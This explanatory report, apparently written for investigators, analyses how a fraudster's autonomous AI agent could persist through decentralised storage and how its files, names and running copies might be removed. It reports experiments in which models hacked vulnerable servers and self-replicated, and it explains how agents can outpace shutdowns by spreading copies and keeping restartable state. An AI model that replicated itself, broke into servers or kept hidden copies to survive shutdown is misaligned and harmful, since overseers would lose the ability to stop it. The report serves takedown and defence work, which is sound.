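The largest part of an agent that runs its own model is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model with 350 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 700 GB. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller open model with about 119 GB of weights. Many agents have no weights of their own and instead pay to query an AI company's model.

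The program code around the model is much smaller. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, had about 8,000 files and 4.7 million words in early 2026, according to *Personality self-replicators*, an analysis of the threat from agents that copy themselves. That much text takes up a few tens of megabytes.

The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another take up only about 50 KB. One of them, SOUL.md, contains the agent's personality and values, and the agent reads it at the start of every session, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from Bau Lab, a university group. Other files hold its memories and plans. Together these files make up the agent's state, which changes as the agent works, so anyone who wants to restart the agent also needs a name that leads to the latest version.

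An agent that earns or spends money needs secrets too, such as passwords and the private key to its cryptocurrency wallet. A careful owner keeps these off public networks.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as copying the model weights, the application code and the software environment they run in. *Personality self-replicators* treats the small text files as the agent, and the model as something the agent can buy anywhere. The second view is more useful to an investigator, who can rarely do much about the weights or the code.

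### Who can refuse each part

IPFS, Filecoin and Arweave treat all files alike, so the same operators decide whether to keep weights, code and state.

| Where the file is | Who can refuse or delete it | How soon that takes effect | What keeps the file there |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPFS | Each node's operator or pinning service | After the operator unpins it and garbage collection runs | A pin, often for a fee |
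| Filecoin, sealed sectors | Each storage provider | Delivery can stop at once, but destroying the file means ending its sectors | A paid deal that someone has to renew |
| Filecoin Onchain Cloud | Each provider | When the provider deletes the data | Monthly payments |
| Arweave | Each miner, and each gateway for its own visitors | At once at a gateway, and after some delay on a miner's disk | One fee at upload, then mining rewards |

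If the fraudster's agent used OpenClaw and an open model, asking these operators to remove the code or the weights is usually pointless, because both are available elsewhere. OpenClaw's code had 51,000 forks, or copies made by other developers on GitHub. Anyone can download open weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In a few of Air and colleagues' tests, an agent that had to copy a model downloaded the weights from Hugging Face without being prompted to.

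Weights are worth a complaint if they are stolen, or if the fraudster has retrained them for crime and few other copies exist. Their size then helps the investigator. Tack, the pinning service that sells to agents without an account, accepts at most 100 MB per request, so a 700 GB model would take 7,000 uploads and cost about $1,700 for two years. Filecoin Onchain Cloud is much cheaper, even though it requires at least two copies:

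700 GB ≈ 0.637 TiB

monthly price = 2 × (0.637 × $2.50 + $0.024) ≈ $3.23

Keeping the copies would cost about $39 a year, which won't stop a determined owner, but they depend on someone continuing to pay. In sealed Filecoin storage, the same model would fill 21 sectors of 32 GiB each, and a provider that ended any one of them would leave its copy incomplete. On Arweave, the model would make up about 0.19% of all data, and a miner with a complete copy of the network's data would lose about 0.37% of its rewards by refusing to store the model.

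The state is a more useful target for removal than the code, but storing it on Tack for two years would cost only the minimum charge, a tenth of a cent. The file fits in a single IPFS block, and many hosts could keep it for years without noticing.

Each time the agent saves a changed state, that state gets a new CID. An agent that saves every hour produces 8,760 versions a year, and a denylist entry for yesterday's version does not block today's. Old versions still matter to the investigator, because someone who restarts the agent from last week's state loses only a week of its memories. On IPFS these versions disappear once nobody pins them, whereas Arweave's miners normally keep every version until an operator adds its ID, or the ID of the bundle that contains it, to a denylist.

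Encryption makes the agent's state harder for hosts to recognise, but it also gives the investigator a way to make the state unusable without removing it. If the only copy of the key was on the seized server, people may still be able to retrieve the file but not to read it.

### Updatable names as a separate weak point

Each saved state has its own CID, so finding the latest one requires a separate record, and that record can fail even when every copy of the state is intact.

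Only someone with an IPNS name's private key can point it to a new CID. By default, Kubo signs IPNS records that last about two days, and the publishing node renews them every few hours. If a fraudster's agent keeps its only key on a server that is then seized and taken offline, the renewals stop, and the name stops working within a few days at most. Anyone who saved the last record can republish it until it expires but can't change or extend it.

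Police who recover the key can publish a newer record that points the name to an empty folder. IPFS software prefers the newest valid record, so anyone who looks up the name will get the empty folder. The older versions remain available to anyone who knows their CIDs. This approach fails if nobody can extract the key. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that create their keys inside a protected part of a processor, which even the person who deployed the agent can't read. Switching off the machine would still end the renewals, unless the agent had arranged for another machine to take over.

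Arweave names last longer. *Ar.io Name System (ArNS)* explains that the registry of names runs on Solana, a separate blockchain, and that gateways use it to find the Arweave transaction a name points to. According to *Name Registration*, someone can use AR.IO's own tokens to lease a name for up to five years at a time or buy it permanently. A leased name may expire while miners keep the state indefinitely. If the fraudster bought the name outright, the investigator has to ask each gateway to block it.

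The registry has also moved. In 2025, *Arweave Name System (ArNS)* still described it as stored on Arweave through a computing system called AO. An agent that relies on such a name therefore depends on AR.IO's maintainers as well as the miners who store its data.

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which can point names on the Ethereum blockchain to IPFS files, gives owners 90 days after expiry to renew, according to its documentation. An investigator waiting for such a name to lapse has to add those 90 days to the expiry date.

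A blockchain can also hold the pointer directly. Autonomys, a company with its own storage network, describes an OpenClaw agent whose builder, 0xAutoJeremy, saves its memories there as separate files. Each memory contains the CID of the one before it. A 15-line smart contract links the agent's wallet address to the CID of the newest memory, because without that starting point nobody could find the rest. A new copy of the agent would recover its past as follows:

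1. It asks the contract for the CID linked to the wallet address.
2. It downloads that memory from the storage network.
3. It reads the previous CID in the memory and downloads that one too.
4. It repeats this until it reaches the first memory.

Anyone with the wallet address can read the memories, but only someone with the private key can add a new one to the contract. The builder kept private keys out of the memories, so a copy that starts with only the address could learn the agent's history but could not spend its money or update its pointer.

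Nobody can erase the contract's past entries from the blockchain, but each contains only a CID. The chain is also convenient for an investigator. This agent's memories are in plain text, so anyone who follows the links gets a complete list of CIDs to report. If one host drops one memory and no other copy exists, the links to everything older are broken. Suppose a chain has 1,000 memories and each is retrievable with probability 0.999:

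chance of recovering all of them = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

On average, a new copy would retrieve about 632 memories before reaching a gap or the end. The builder could avoid this weakness by periodically saving a full list of CIDs.

### How many refusals it takes

Suppose *n* hosts have the agent's latest state, and the investigator complains to all of them. If each drops the file with probability 0.9 and decides independently, the chance that at least one copy survives is:

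chance of survival = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

| Independent hosts | Chance that a copy survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Removal becomes unlikely once a file has a few dozen independent hosts, even if the hosts are very cooperative. The 0.9 chance that a host complies with such a complaint is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured it.

The investigator should count operators rather than nodes, because one operator often holds several copies. If a single pinning service holds 15 of the 20 copies, it will probably delete all of them or none. If five other operators hold one copy each, there are only six independent decisions, and the chance that at least one copy survives falls to 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

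Separate operators may also remove the same content at once because they load the same denylist, rent servers from the same cloud company or answer to the same court. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a single decision by a denylist maintainer, cloud company or court removes all 20 copies, and that otherwise the hosts decide independently. The chance of survival is then 0.7 × 0.88, or about 61%, and adding more hosts of the same kind could not raise it above 70%.

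Differences between hosts make it more likely that a copy survives. If 18 of the 20 hosts always comply and two never do, the average probability of dropping the file is still 0.9, but a copy always survives. Shadow libraries have volunteers who refuse to comply. A fraudster's agent probably has only the fraudster, though admirers or paying customers could also refuse to drop its files.

The formula also covers only one round of complaints. If the hosts that kept the file the first time give in to a second complaint with the same probability, each of the 20 now keeps it with probability 0.01:

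1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

That overstates the investigator's chances, because a host that has refused once is likely to refuse again. New copies can also appear between the two rounds, and a copy on a memory stick isn't counted among the hosts until someone puts it online.

A surviving copy may be unreachable. If each of the 20 copies has a 10% chance of surviving, and its host is online and reachable only half the time, a search at a given moment has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one. Someone who searches again the next day may succeed, so a single failed search is poor evidence of removal.

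The state is also of limited use to someone who can't find the latest version. If a copy survives with probability 0.88 and the machine that renews the agent's IPNS name stays online with probability 0.5, the chance of both is 44%, again assuming the two are independent. They aren't independent if the same machine stores the state and renews the name, because one order to its hosting company can then remove both.

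### Why a large model is easier to damage

A file of 700 GB in blocks of 1 MB has 700,000 blocks, and a complete download needs them all. If each block is unavailable with probability one in a million:

chance of a complete file = (1 − 0.000001)^700,000 ≈ 50%

On average, only 0.7 blocks are missing, yet half of all attempts to retrieve the file fail. If the file were split into 256 KiB blocks, as on Arweave, it would have about 2.7 million blocks, and only about 7% of attempts would succeed at the same loss rate. A 50 KB state file stored in a single block would be complete 99.9999% of the time.

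This calculation applies to a file with one copy, or one whose copies are all missing the same blocks. Suppose instead that two hosts each lack one block in a million, at random. A downloader can take each block from either host, so a block is unavailable only when both lack it, which has a probability of one in a trillion. The chance that the model is incomplete is then about one in 1.4 million.

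Blocks also tend to disappear together. A broken disk or a terminated Filecoin sector removes thousands of neighbouring blocks at once, so in practice, a copy is more likely to be whole or badly damaged than to be missing a single block.

An incomplete download doesn't prove that nobody can run the model either, so an investigator should report only that the particular copy is incomplete. A 1 MB block is about 0.00014% of the file, and the model might work almost normally with zeros in its place. Publishers also usually divide large models into many files, so someone with one damaged file needs to replace only that file.

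### The leaked LLaMA weights

The best-known attempt to withdraw model weights from the internet began in 2023. On 24 February Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. A week later a BitTorrent link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts. BitTorrent resembles IPFS in that people who download a file pass parts of it on to others. The package contained four models, and at two bytes per weight it was about a third the size of the 700 GB example:

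(7 + 13 + 33 + 65) billion × 2 bytes = 236 GB

CyberScoop soon found the weights "easily available" through several torrents. Users also posted the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. GitHub (2023) processed one of these against a network of 403 repositories, because Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed to the same extent as the original. GitHub is built for code and limits file sizes, so many of those repositories probably contained download scripts rather than the weights. The repository count is therefore a poor measure of how many copies of the weights Meta removed.

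In June 2023, two US senators complained that LLaMA had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They blamed Meta for vetting applicants too lightly. By then the takedowns had reached two companies' websites, but they could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

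Users also prepared for further removals. The page *Alpaca (fine-tuned natively) 7B model download for Alpaca.cpp, Llama.cpp, and Dalai* offers a second copy of a model derived from LLaMA, "in case that one gets taken down". In 2023 one version of Alpaca was also on IPFS, with download instructions that linked to it through three gateways. Cloudflare has since retired its gateway, one of the three. Nodes may still have the file, but nobody seems to have published a check of whether they do.

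The LLaMA leak shows that takedowns come too late once many people want a file and can store it. It is weaker evidence about an agent's state, because many researchers and hobbyists had a use for LLaMA. If an agent writes phishing pages, hardly anyone except the fraudster who runs it and his customers has a reason to keep its saved state.

### Agents that already use these networks

Few published records show where agents keep their files. The largest source is ERC-8004, a system that lets agents register an identity on a blockchain. Each registration can point to a small file with the agent's description and the addresses of its services. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines all 173,473 registrations on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

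IPFS was common only on Base, where about 5% of registrations, or roughly 2,500, pointed to it. Across the three blockchains, about 97,000 registrations contained the file itself. No pinning service or storage provider can remove those files, because they are part of the blockchain's record. Registration files don't normally contain an agent's memories or code, but a 50 KB state is small enough that it could be stored in one, so an investigator should check what a registration contains as well as where it points.

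Most of the registered agents may never have run. Xiong and colleagues found a valid file with at least one declared service for only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) obtained readable descriptions for just 72 of the first 10,000 agents, mainly because the registered web addresses returned something else. Many owners had probably never published a proper file, though some may have let theirs lapse, so the figure doesn't measure how quickly agents' files disappear.

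Some developers store agents' memories on these networks. *AgentDB*, by gitsofaryan, encrypts an agent's memories, stores them on IPFS and Filecoin through the hosting company Storacha, and tracks them through IPNS. The project advertises "permanent" memory, but Storacha wound down its service in 2026. Memories survived only if Storacha or their owners moved them, or if someone else had a copy. The agent would also have needed a working IPNS key to record where its later memories were stored.

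These examples show that developers have tried the method, but not how many working agents depend on it. There also seems to be no published case of anyone trying to remove an agent's state from IPFS, Filecoin or Arweave.

### One willing host, or a machine to run on

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that control by cloud companies and governments can make self-supporting agents rarer but can't rule them out. An agent that pays with cryptocurrency can spread across companies and countries, so a refusal by any one of them doesn't end it. The argument is even stronger for stored files, because a single host, even an untrustworthy one, is enough to keep a 50 KB state retrievable, and anyone who fetches the state can put it back on IPFS.

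A host can deliver the agent's state for decades without the agent ever running. To run it, someone has to start a machine, load the code, connect it to a model and supply the secrets.

Qu and colleagues recognise this problem in their account of how agents could become independent. An agent that earns its own money but runs on one machine still stops when the hosting company shuts that machine down, whatever its bank balance. To escape this dependence, it has to start new copies faster than others shut them down:

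rate of new copies > rate of shutdowns

If each copy lasts ten days on average and starts another every five, the number of copies tends to grow. A single copy's line can still die out if that copy is shut down before it starts another. With constant rates and independent copies, the probability of extinction is the shutdown rate divided by the rate of new copies, or 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 50%. For ten copies it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Shutdowns are therefore far more likely to eliminate every copy early on, when there are few.

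If an AI agent's code and state remain in storage after its last running copy stops, a person or another program can start it again, as long as they can find and read the files. An investigator who shuts down every machine running the agent but leaves those files online may therefore have stopped it only temporarily.

For an agent that runs its own model, computing costs far more than storage. Air and colleagues used a 119 GB model that needed two powerful graphics processors, which they estimated would rent for $5 to $8 an hour, or $3,600 to $5,760 for 30 days. Storing two copies of the weights on Filecoin Onchain Cloud for the same period would cost about 59 cents. An agent that loses its income would therefore lose its machine before its monthly storage, and anything it had already paid to put on Arweave could remain.

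An agent that buys answers from a model company needs much less. *Personality self-replicators* points out that some hosting companies' free plans would be enough to run one. The model company can close the agent's account, though the agent may be able to switch to another company. The analysis lists four ways to shut down agents that copy themselves, none of which involves deleting stored files: acting through hosting companies, acting through model providers, cutting off their money and exploiting flaws in their software. It expects shutdown to range from simple, for an agent on an ordinary server, to very difficult, for one that uses an open model on machines nobody controls centrally. A project called Moltbunker claimed to offer such machines to agents. The analysis judged it probably a scam, but considered it plausible that a working equivalent would appear within a year.

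Experiments on self-replication suggest that agents don't need storage networks to spread. Air and colleagues told models to break into deliberately vulnerable servers, copy a model there and start it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and the small open model Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. In one test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Most successful copies received their weights directly from the previous machine, so blocking a CID would not have stopped them.

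The servers in these tests had easy flaws and few defences, and the models were told which one to attack. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better at finding such servers. The tests measured what the models could do when instructed. According to the same paper, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations by the end of 2025.

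One willing host is enough to keep a file retrievable, but an agent also needs somewhere to run. The investigator's most urgent requests should therefore go to the companies that could run the fraudster's agent, starting with any server or model account that is still open. The next priority is control of the wallet and IPNS keys, which can cut off money and stop updates even if copies of the state survive. Complaints to storage operators take longer and are less likely to reach every copy, but they make a restart harder, especially if only a few independent hosts hold the state.
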